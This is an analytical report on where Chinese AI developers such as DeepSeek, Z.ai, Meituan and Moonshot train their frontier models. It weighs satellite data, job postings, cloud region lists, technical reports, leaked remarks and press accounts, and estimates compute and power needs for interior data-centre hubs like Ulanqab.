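Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that cooling equipment makes large data centres discoverable. The directory is therefore more likely to include big new campuses with outdoor machinery, the kind companies build on cheap land in Inner Mongolia. A developer renting several floors of an existing building in Beijing or Shanghai could have thousands of chips there unnoticed.

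Epoch AI's inclusion rules strengthen this bias. With some exceptions, it covers only data centres that started operating in 2024 or later, and it prioritises the largest, although it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. It acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. It also can't yet model buildings without obvious outdoor cooling, such as Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

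The directory's omission of older Chinese campuses is its most serious gap for identifying where training happens. Sinocities reports that Chindata, ByteDance's supplier, signed a ten-year agreement with a state-owned company in Zhangjiakou in 2022. Buildings from that period could easily hold AI chips now and still fall outside the directory's date limit. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus became recognizable as an AI site because Alibaba installed new chillers. But an H20 uses much less power than Nvidia's newest chips, so a company could spread H20s across ordinary racks and keep its existing cooling.

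Export controls also make some owners harder to trace. If smuggled chips do make up a third of China's computing capacity, their owners have good reason to avoid announcements, which are one of the main ways researchers learn about a site. The chips could be in eastern cities, the interior or both. Even when analysts find a building, they may not learn who rents it.

At the start of 2026 the three campuses had about 174,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of the two million implied for the whole country, so the directory's Chinese entries cannot be used to calculate what share of the country's AI computing is in the interior. Epoch AI estimates that the directory as a whole covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%, but most of its sites are American. The first version, in November 2025, had only 13 sites, all in the United States.

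Outsiders would also find it hard to extend the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a firm with a similar model, sells its results privately.

The bias is weaker in comparisons between interior hubs. A new 200-megawatt campus in Qingyang or Zhongwei would need the same rows of chillers as one in Ulanqab, so it would be just as easy to recognise. A thorough search that found no such campus in Qingyang or Zhongwei would be fairly strong evidence that the largest new AI sites are being built closer to Beijing.

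## What companies disclose about their staff, clouds and training clusters

Companies know what their chips are computing, which satellite images can't show, but they gain little by naming the place where they trained a model. Most of what they publish about their computing serves another purpose, such as recruiting staff or helping cloud customers place an order. A company with restricted Nvidia chips also has a reason not to disclose where it trained a model. Companies that do name a place usually own the data centre and want to sell capacity in it.

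### Where the developers hire

Wu, Denain and Ho studied job postings from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax for Epoch AI in June 2026 (*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*). Of the postings with a stated location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% listed Beijing. American frontier developers' postings are even more concentrated, with about 85% in San Francisco.

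Job adverts are good evidence of where people work, because giving the wrong city would waste the employer's time, but they are poor evidence of where the chips are. ChinaTalk assumes 500 staff for a 400-megawatt data centre. If a developer ran such a site itself and a tenth of the jobs were vacant, it would need 50 adverts, or about 3% of the 1,604. The adverts for a large training site in Inner Mongolia could therefore easily be among the 7% that are for jobs outside the three cities.

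Many sites would produce no job adverts from the developer, because when a developer rents its computing, the landlord or cloud company hires the technicians. For ByteDance and Alibaba, the study appears to focus on the research teams, Seed and Qwen, while Alibaba Cloud runs Alibaba's data centres. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so the combined percentages are weak evidence about it, though it advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia.

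Model registrations have the same weakness. Companies must register public-facing AI models with regulators before launch, and Qian found in *China's AI Landscape* that five eastern provinces and cities account for more than 80% of the activity in over 6,000 records. Some of that concentration comes from local government rewards. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for some foundation models. These payments give a developer a good reason to register in Hangzhou even if its chips are elsewhere.

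The job adverts are more useful for learning how start-ups get their computing. Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud capacity and procure data centres, and one of its adverts described combining public cloud with "self-built intelligent computing centers". MiniMax was recruiting people to help build its own data centres. Wu and colleagues found no mention of renting from foreign clouds, though a company would be unlikely to advertise that. A start-up that rents can train only where a cloud company has enough chips to offer.

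### Where the clouds offer large clusters

Cloud companies publish lists of regions so that customers know where they can order services. Customers would soon complain about mistakes, so the lists are reliable about what is for sale, but they needn't include machines that a company keeps for its own models. The table below compares Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones*, Tencent Cloud's *Instance Regions*, Huawei Cloud's *Supported Regions*, Baidu AI Cloud's *Region* and Volcengine (2021), a guide from ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. It covers mainland China and leaves out Baidu's two regions for financial customers.

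| Company | What the list covers | Last updated | Regions in eastern hubs | Regions in interior hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Large AI clusters | March 2026 | Hangzhou, Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen | Ulanqab |
| Tencent | Clusters of Nvidia chips | August 2024 | Shanghai, Beijing, Nanjing, Guangzhou | None |
| ByteDance | Machine-learning platform | October 2022 | Beijing | None |
| Huawei | A service linking networks | No date | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen | Ulanqab, Guiyang |
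| Baidu | Cloud services in general | No date | Beijing, Baoding, Guangzhou, Suzhou | None |

Every region in the table is in a hub on the loosest reading of the official map, but only Ulanqab and Guiyang are on the strictest. An intermediate reading requires a site to be inside one of the ten clusters, which can't be checked for most entries because they give only a city. Baidu's Baoding region is an exception, since it is in Hebei and therefore in the Beijing hub, but outside the Zhangjiakou cluster.

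Region names can also be misleading. UCloud's list of rental zones includes "North China 2A", and only the code beside it, *cn-wlcb*, shows that the machines are in Ulanqab (Wulanchabu in Chinese). Another company's "Beijing" region could include data centres in Hebei.

Only the Alibaba and Tencent lists are about AI clusters. Tencent's is more than two years old, but it covers the period when Chinese developers were first building large language models. Tencent had already built a data centre in Guizhou, yet it offered Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, only in Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing. At that time, at least, the best training chips it rented out were near its customers. ByteDance's list is from just before the chatbot boom, so it doesn't show where Volcano Engine has its clusters now.

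Alibaba's documents give different regions for its AI cluster service, Lingjun. The March 2026 list gives five mainland regions. According to an undated product page, *PAI-Lingjun Intelligent Computing Service*, the service is available only in Ulanqab and Singapore. According to *Manage quotas*, from December 2025, customers can manage network quotas only in Ulanqab and Heyuan, a city in Guangdong outside the Shaoguan cluster.

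Ulanqab is the only place that appears in all three documents. The product page is probably the oldest of the three, because its example of a model customers can train is Llama 2, from 2023. If so, Alibaba first offered these clusters in Ulanqab and added the eastern cities later. Alibaba also says the service can run tens of thousands of servers in parallel, far more than a frontier training run needs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Ulanqab has a single cluster of that size.

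Alibaba lists Zhangjiakou among its regions for running finished models, but not in its March list of large AI clusters or its list for distributed training. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that the Zhangbei campus there has H20 chips, which are better at inference. The lists cover only what Alibaba sells, so it may still use the campus to train its own models.

Huawei has gone further inland than the others. According to China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026), which reposts a Huawei Cloud text, the company first installed its CloudMatrix system in Ulanqab. The system links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they work like a single server. At the June 2025 launch of a cloud service based on CloudMatrix, a Huawei executive said the company could join 432 of these systems into a training cluster of up to 160,000 chips, as reported in Huanqiu's *华为云基于CloudMatrix384的昇腾AI云服务全面上线*.

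Huawei rates each system at 289 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the full cluster would have about 125,000 petaflops, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for VNET's whole campus in Ulanqab. The executive was describing the largest cluster the design allows and named no site where Huawei had built one.

### Alibaba's claim that training is moving west

Alibaba Cloud's Wang Zhaoyang has made the clearest company statement about where training happens, claiming that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users. In The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Wang says the early clusters had several thousand chips and were around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. In Caixin Global, Wang says the clusters now in places like Ulanqab have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

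Wang's "west" covers a different area from the programme's interior hubs. Caixin Global describes the big clusters as west of the Hu Huanyong Line, which runs from Heihe in the far north-east to Tengchong in the south-west and separates crowded eastern China from the sparsely populated west. Ulanqab, Zhongwei and Qingyang are west of the line, and so is Zhangjiakou, although it belongs to an eastern hub. Guiyang is well to the east. By this definition, a training run in Zhangjiakou would support Wang's claim, but one in Guizhou would not.

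Wang is well placed to know where Alibaba builds, but knows less about where its competitors train. Alibaba Cloud also sells capacity in Ulanqab, so it benefits if customers see the city as the natural place for large training runs. Both newspapers rely on Wang for the claim, so their agreement adds little evidence. Neither links a particular frontier model to training there.

The part about training has some independent support. Interconnected's *Why China's Road to Self-Driving Goes Through Inner Mongolia* describes a computing centre in Ulanqab that Alibaba Cloud and the carmaker XPeng announced for training self-driving software. XPeng is a real customer with a stated purpose, although a driving model is very different from a frontier language model. Alibaba Cloud's *Use cases*, a guide to what customers can do with Lingjun, includes training M6, Alibaba's own trillion-parameter model,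 but gives no location.

Alibaba's latest product doesn't fit the part about inference well. In August 2026 the company began renting out systems built around its M890 chip, with Ulanqab as the first region, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). The systems are designed for inference with models of up to 10 trillion parameters, and were already running Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max for users. This evidence about inference is the strongest from any company linking frontier models to an interior hub.

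Some of Wang's other remarks also make the division less clear. Wang told Chen that every chip at the site is "either training AI models or generating tokens", and according to The Standard's version, some inference can tolerate the delay from a distant city. Huawei similarly advertises that customers can use a system for inference by day and for training by night, when fewer people are asking questions. If companies do this routinely, a data centre may not have a fixed role.

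Wang is more convincing on why Alibaba chose the city. According to Chen, Wang named market proximity, cost and technical needs as the reasons, with low electricity prices the most decisive, and did not list state policy. As a salesman, Wang has reason to prefer talking about prices over government guidance, but the explanation fits the cost calculations for large sites. Wang also told Caixin Global that the main bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply, which would make a place with spare electricity attractive even without a discount.

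### What technical reports reveal

Developers write technical reports for other researchers, who want to know how a model works and rarely care where its chips are. But a report can still contain enough detail to show how large a site the developer needed.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a good example. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token:

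6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish a training run of about 10²⁵ calculations in about 28 days. Meta's Llama 3 run took about three times as much chip time.

Those 10,000 chips would draw about 18 megawatts, including cooling. China already had 42 clusters of at least ten thousand AI chips by the end of 2025, so DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro in many places, including an ordinary data centre near an eastern city. Using electricity from Ulanqab instead of Beijing would have saved 3 to 4.5 million yuan over the 28 days, which is small compared with the roughly 90 million yuan it would have cost to rent the chips at an assumed $2 an hour each.

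The estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and everything after pre-training, which could together use several times as much computing. But a developer can spread that work over a year, and the same 10,000 chips could do ten times the estimated computing in a little over nine months. The case for a gigawatt site therefore depends on much larger future models, faster development or a great deal of inference, rather than on the size of V4-Pro.

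Based on details in the report, DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips for at least most of the pre-training. DeepSeek built its main calculation software for both training and inference, and much of it is specific to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also tested one method for moving data between chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the speed gains it reports are for inference and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

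Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the industry from its job adverts. In an advert for an inference specialist, ByteDance asked for experience with Nvidia's software. Another advert listed knowledge of Huawei's Ascend chips, or those of the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, as a preference. The researchers' best guess is that developers often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. One exception they cite is Z.ai's GLM-Image, which the company says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. It has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the largest Chinese models.

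This pattern weakens the case that frontier models are pre-trained at some of the interior's biggest campuses. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Horinger both use Huawei chips. If Wu and colleagues are right, these campuses are more likely to run finished models or do the later training that improves a pre-trained model. VNET's mention of training-related requests could also fit this later training.

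A model may be trained at more than one site. After pre-training V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained one combined model to imitate them all. The specialists didn't depend on one another during training, so DeepSeek could have trained them in different cities, though nothing suggests that it did.

### What listed companies report about money

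MiniMax and Z.ai have sold shares in Hong Kong, so they must publish accounts. Investors care about how much computing costs and where revenue comes from, and the location of a rented server has little effect on either.

MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing for its M1 model, according to Qian. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for around 500 chips for three weeks. This is far too little to pre-train a frontier model, so it probably covers only the last stage of M1's training. A cluster of that size would draw less than one megawatt, which almost any commercial data centre could supply, so the disclosure doesn't help narrow down where the chips were.

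Wu and colleagues report that Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure. Those customers supply the machines for much of Z.ai's inference, so training may take up a larger share of the computing Z.ai arranges for itself. If so, a Z.ai data centre would be better evidence of training than a ByteDance one, which could just as easily be serving ByteDance's many users. But revenue is only a rough guide to computing use, and Z.ai also sells online access to its models.

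### China Telecom's named training site

The state-owned China Telecom does name a training site. Its *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) says the company trained an earlier model on 640 Nvidia A100 chips, then moved to the Shanghai centre of its cloud business, ctyun, where it used a cluster of about 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips. The company owns both the model and the centre, so naming the site advertises its cloud. Because the Ascend chips are Chinese, the disclosure also avoided questions about export controls.

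Shanghai is in the Yangtze River Delta hub, though the city's name alone doesn't show whether the centre is in the official cluster on the city's western edge. China Telecom trained this series in Shanghai even though it has had its own data centre in the interior, near Hohhot, since the early 2010s. That choice is informative because a state-owned company is more likely than a private one to follow official guidance. The company may simply have installed its first large Ascend cluster in Shanghai and used what was available.

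China Telecom's later descriptions are vaguer about location. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) covers models, the largest with more than a trillion parameters, and refers to "Ascend NPU clusters" (NPU is Huawei's term for its AI chips). *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), which covers the newest series, describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards from "a large-scale production cluster". Neither phrase identifies a place, so the company could have kept training in Shanghai or moved inland.

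The cluster for Xing 4 is large enough for frontier work. According to Huawei's figures, as reposted by China Research Collective, its 8,192 cards provide about 6,200 petaflops at 16-bit precision, the same as 6,200 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about six and a half weeks. Huawei chips therefore don't rule out pre-training a large model, so it remains possible that a frontier developer has done it at one of the Huawei campuses in Inner Mongolia.

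The way China Telecom's engineers organised the work would also make it easier to divide between sites. They keep the heaviest traffic inside closely linked groups of chips, and the groups mainly exchange the adjustments calculated for the model. For 285 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is about 570 gigabytes. A one-terabit-per-second link could send it in under five seconds, while a training step took 24 to 36 seconds in the company's tests on 1,024 chips. The company also keeps the chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning separate from those that update the model, so two nearby data centres could share either kind of work.

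China Telecom's models, however, are some way from the frontier. Qian found that state telecoms companies play a secondary part in model development; China Telecom had five registered models and China Mobile had three. Xing 4's 285-billion-parameter model is about the size of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model and less than a fifth the size of V4-Pro. It also uses attention methods developed by DeepSeek and Z.ai. China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter version, but the Shanghai disclosure is mainly evidence of how a state company behaves. Frontier developers choose from different stocks of chips, and most have no data centre of their own to promote.

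## What the press has reported about individual developers

Frontier developers rarely name their training sites, so most public information about those sites comes from journalists. In 2026 reporters linked DeepSeek and Z.ai to data centres of about a gigawatt each. Most of this coverage goes back to a few Bloomberg stories based on anonymous sources, so several articles about the same site may all rely on one source.

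### DeepSeek's earlier chips

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that was buying AI chips before it made language models. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) describes two of the fund's clusters, Firefly I with 1,100 chips and Firefly II with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The A100 is one generation older than the H100 and about a third as fast at 16-bit precision. Running at 40% of its peak speed, Firefly II would need about three months to repeat the pre-training of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, but DeepSeek has since bought newer chips.

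The most specific claim that DeepSeek has trained a frontier model in an interior hub comes from the US government. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. American rules bar their sale to China. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The model was presumably V4, which came out as a preview in April.

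The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Officials in Washington were arguing at the time about which Nvidia chips China should be allowed to buy, and a story about smuggled Blackwells was useful in that argument. The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips to train its next model, which gives the claim about the chips some support. The official is the only source for the location and was only fairly sure of it.

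The official's claim that DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia in February is also odd, because two months later the company was hiring people to build one. DeepSeek may have been renting space there, or the official may have confused a planned site with a working one.

### The Ulanqab project

The best evidence that DeepSeek intends to build in Ulanqab is its job adverts. In April 2026 it advertised several senior posts in the city at up to 30,000 yuan a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*. The hires would manage a data centre from the start of the project through construction to daily operation. Their jobs would be much the same whether the centre was used to train models or to respond to users.

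Bloomberg reported at the end of July that DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. DeepSeek would construct its own building and rent more space from other companies. Two people familiar with the project said DeepSeek was pushing to have at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. They did not know which chips it would use. DeepSeek didn't comment, but it said in another job advert that new staff would help build a gigawatt-class campus.

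That opening date is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the first five buildings on VNET's campus in the same city took about a year each from cleared land to operation, and that the next four will take about two. At a similar pace, a project that was recruiting its managers in April 2026 would open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Rented space could be ready much sooner.

Some accounts describe the project as further along than it is. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), an AI-generated digest of a longer Chinese report, lists DeepSeek among the companies that have already built computing infrastructure in Ulanqab. But in the same month Global Times, a state newspaper celebrating the city's boom, wrote that DeepSeek was "reportedly" planning a data centre there. The digest may be describing a planned data centre as finished, or DeepSeek may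 already be using someone else's facility. DeepSeek has never acknowledged the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Ulanqab is in the Inner Mongolia hub, but only its Jining industrial park belongs to the official cluster. None of these reports gives the location of DeepSeek's site precisely enough to show whether it is in the cluster.

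### 160,000 chips for inference

In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in the building and use them to answer users, with no plan for now to train on them, according to TechNode's summary. How soon DeepSeek gets the chips depends on how many Huawei can make. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, so 160,000 would be about a fifth of a year's output at that rate.

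DeepSeek's move to Ulanqab is weak evidence about where frontier models are trained, although it is probably the best-known case of a frontier developer going to an interior hub. The company trained every model it had released by late 2026 without the new building, and the only chips so far linked to the building are for inference. The project is in an official hub, but using it for inference departs from the plan, because planners wanted time-sensitive work for users to stay near the cities.

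The report also does not rule out training there later. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an engineering analysis for a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips in large linked systems draw about 23 megawatts. At that rate, 160,000 chips would draw about 230 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the planned gigawatt, and nobody has reported what the remaining power is for.

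The 160,000 chips could also train a large model if DeepSeek changed its plans. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them would take about 49 days to pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. All 160,000 would take just over two weeks if they worked together as efficiently as the 50,000.

DeepSeek has a good reason to prefer using Huawei chips for inference, though. Cunningham estimates that replacing one Nvidia GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, takes about three Huawei 950DTs for inference but eight to ten for training. If DeepSeek had 10,000 GB300s answering users, it could free them all for training by buying about 30,000 950DTs to take over that work. Training on the 950DTs instead would add the equivalent of only 3,000 to 3,750 GB300s. A developer with both kinds of chip should therefore train on the Nvidia ones, and may well keep them somewhere else.

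The two uses are also less distinct than the report implies. Cunningham puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips could handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion even if every user chose the larger V4-Pro. Ten times as many chips could handle at least 31 trillion. DeepSeek may expect demand to grow that much by 2028. In the meantime, spare chips in Ulanqab could generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which would make the site part of training.

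According to The Next Web, DeepSeek may not have signed a contract for the Huawei order and is reportedly developing its own inference chip with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

### The leaked remarks of DeepSeek's founder

A purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026. If it is genuine, it contains the most detailed account of the company's chips.

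The meeting almost certainly took place. ChainCatcher, a news site, described a four-hour online meeting in mid-May, to which each investor could send two people. Momentum Works had written about the meeting before the document began to circulate, and published *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* the day after it did.

It is less certain what Liang said there. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by Zhang Yushuo, quotes minutes seen by the business news service Yicai. The quotation closely matches the transcript, but the match proves little if the minutes are the same document, which they might be. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), a Bloomberg report, said the company had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports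 of the comments to investors. That suggests the reports had some basis, although inaccurate ones might have annoyed him just as much. Bloomberg couldn't verify the text, and the document includes a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

The transcript also has garbled passages and misnamed models, which are typical of automatic transcription. The general argument is probably Liang's, but the individual numbers could easily be wrong.

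According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang expected to buy many more machines over the following months, nearly all of them from Nvidia. Huawei had allotted the company about 16,000 of its 950-series chips, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 Blackwells. These were enough to train a current-generation model but not a next-generation one, and their main purpose was to help Huawei improve its software. Liang was raising money for chips, so he had a reason to stress how few the company had, but these numbers are at least consistent with each other.

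They also make the American official's claim easier to believe, and show why outsiders can't check it. If most of the 20,000 had just arrived in May, DeepSeek must have trained V4 with fewer than 10,000. That many H100s would draw about 2% of the power that Ulanqab's data centres were using in early 2026, so V4's entire training cluster could have been there unnoticed, without its own building.

According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek could start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters, three times as many as V4-Pro uses for each token, at the end of 2026 at the earliest. 20,000 H100s could pre-train it on the same amount of text as V4-Pro in about six weeks. DeepSeek therefore expected to begin its next big training run about a year before the new building in Ulanqab opens, on chips that would need less than 4% of the building's planned power.

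Liang does not name a location in the transcript. The closest clue is a remark that DeepSeek has built all its clusters itself. This does not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's report that DeepSeek will rent space in Ulanqab, because a company can put its own chips in somebody else's building. DeepSeek may already have done this, in Inner Mongolia or elsewhere.

Liang's reported remarks fit the chip-access explanation better than the others. He is quoted as wanting to buy every chip available at a reasonable price, and as saying that DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" ones. He mentions electricity mainly as a drawback of Huawei's 950, which he expects will no longer be worth running within a couple of years because it uses too much power. A company in that position would probably put its Nvidia chips wherever it could get them running soonest, and would have little reason to publish their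 location.

### Z.ai's gigawatt site

Z.ai's data centre would be much stronger evidence about training, because its reported purpose is to train the company's GLM models. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Z.ai had finished building the one-gigawatt site, filled it with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. The account comes from one unnamed person, and Z.ai hasn't confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

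Tom's Hardware reported that that person didn't disclose the location, the cost or how long construction took. The only hint of the location came in September, when a Bloomberg report from Ulanqab, carried by The Star, mentioned DeepSeek and Z.ai among the companies building data centres of a gigawatt or more "in the area". That area covers all of north and north-west China, including places outside any hub, such as Datong. The site could be anywhere from an hour or two to most of a day by train from Z.ai's headquarters in Beijing.

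The reports also disagree about whether Z.ai has finished its data centre. Ten days after the first story, Bloomberg described the project as still under way, according to 凤凰网's summary, and The Star's September article describes Z.ai as "erecting" the centre. The most likely explanation is that the building is complete but most of the chips are missing.

The supply of chips makes this almost certain. Cunningham's figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts per Huawei chip, including its share of the surrounding system. A gigawatt site would need about 580,000 to 700,000 of these chips to use all its power, depending on how much goes to cooling. That is at least 70% of those Huawei shipped in 2025. Z.ai would have had to outbid Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for most of a year's production.

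No source says how much of the site is running. Bloomberg's source said that Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but did not make clear whether they are at this site. Five clusters of that size would draw only about 70 megawatts but would still be large enough to train a frontier model. The one-gigawatt figure therefore describes what Z.ai hopes to do at the site and is a poor guide to what it can do now.

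The evidence about Z.ai's chips is stronger than the evidence about its training site. Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026) reports that Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), openly said the company was speeding up its use of Chinese chips. The United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which cut off its legal supply from Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. If so, GLM-5.2 is a much more important exception to the general preference for training on Nvidia chips than the small GLM-Image is.

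Zhang Peng's reason for buying more chips was that demand had risen since February, which suggests the chips are for inference as well as training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July because it was short of computing power. Z.ai could also run short, and a half-empty data centre meant for training would be an obvious place to find capacity for its users.

If the site turns out to be in Ulanqab or Horinger, it would be the clearest case yet of a frontier developer building a training centre in an interior hub, though the reason for the choice would still be hard to determine. Z.ai has more to gain from cheap electricity than DeepSeek does because it relies on Chinese chips that use a lot of power.

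### Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips

Meituan, a food-delivery company in Beijing, is not usually counted among the leading model developers. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. This is the largest training run on Chinese hardware for which a company has given details. Cunningham checked whether those details make sense.

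Meituan's LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 10²⁵ calculations, nearly the same as the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Meituan didn't name the chip it used, but said it has less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

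Cunningham assumes that the chips reached 30% of their peak speed, which Huawei has reported for a smaller run, and that failures and restarts took up part of the time. On those assumptions, 50,000 chips would finish in about 33 days, or nearly twice that if breakdowns were frequent. Meituan says the run never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. Outsiders can't verify this, and the company hasn't published how long the run took or how often machines failed. The claim is still plausible, and Cunningham found nothing inconsistent in it.

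LongCat performs below the leading models, so its training run doesn't show where a frontier model was trained. But LongCat is as large as V4-Pro, so it is stronger evidence than China Telecom's Xing 4 that the campuses full of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia could be used for training as well as inference.

Cunningham's account gives no location for the cluster, and its size doesn't narrow the possibilities much. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 28,000 standard racks, though the older chips probably use less. The China Unicom park in Huailai, near Beijing, has 47,200 racks, so the cluster could fit into a single existing data centre within reach of Meituan's head office. It could also fit into less than half the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus in Horinger, which probably contains 910B chips. No published account links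 Meituan to either place.

The cluster's design suggests a single site or a few buildings close together. Meituan grouped up to 48 machines into tightly linked units, joined the units with a special network, and said this layout made pre-training about 30% faster. An ordinary connection between two cities would have erased much of that gain.

### Moonshot, Huawei and the larger companies

Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the top American models when it came out in July 2026, but it probably needed only a little more than twice as much computing for pre-training as LongCat. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham based this estimate on LongCat's figure. On the same assumptions, 50,000 GB300s could pre-train K3 in five days, and 5,000 could do it in about seven weeks. A cluster of 5,000 could be in almost any large Chinese data centre.

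The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model, because researchers first test designs and data on smaller versions. They can do much of that testing on whatever chips are free. Cunningham thinks Moonshot and DeepSeek both still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training. Moonshot therefore has the same reason as DeepSeek to train wherever those chips are, and its shortage in July suggests it had little choice about the location.

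Both places linked to Moonshot so far are in interior hubs. Official media said Guizhou supplied some of the computing used to train Kimi, and Alibaba's new systems in Ulanqab run K3 for users. The evidence for inference in Ulanqab is considerably stronger than that for training in Guizhou.

Huawei is unusual because it makes chips, owns data centres in the interior and trains its own Pangu models. It reported training Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which would need less than 9 megawatts. The same official claim about Guizhou covers Pangu, and is more believable for Huawei than for Moonshot or DeepSeek because Huawei has long had a data centre in the province. But Huawei could have had 6,000 of its own chips available at several sites.

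The leaked DeepSeek transcript suggests that the largest internet companies have far more room to choose. Liang thought each might be getting well over 100,000 of Huawei's latest chips, compared with DeepSeek's 16,000. Alibaba and ByteDance also train models abroad. Inside China, The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* repeats a list from Yicai that puts both companies in Ulanqab, along with Apple and Kuaishou. The inclusion of Apple and Kuaishou is a reason to treat such lists with caution, because companies rent data centres for many reasons other than training frontier models.

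It is harder to tell where Tencent and MiniMax train their models. Tencent's old list of rental clusters includes only eastern cities, and MiniMax's recruitment for its own data centres mainly suggests that its rented computing was no longer enough.

The table's last column rates the evidence that a developer trained a frontier model at the site. This evidence is often much weaker than the evidence that the site exists.

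| Developer | Headquarters | Reported site | Hub or not | Stated use | Evidence of frontier training there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Ulanqab, 1 GW, planned | Interior hub | Inference on the first 160,000 chips | Very weak; opens in late 2027 at the earliest |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Inner Mongolia, existing data centre | Interior hub | Training, according to a US official | Weak; one unnamed official |
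| Z.ai | Beijing | North or north-west China, 1 GW, partly running | Unknown | Training GLM models | Moderate for training, from one unnamed source; very weak for the place |
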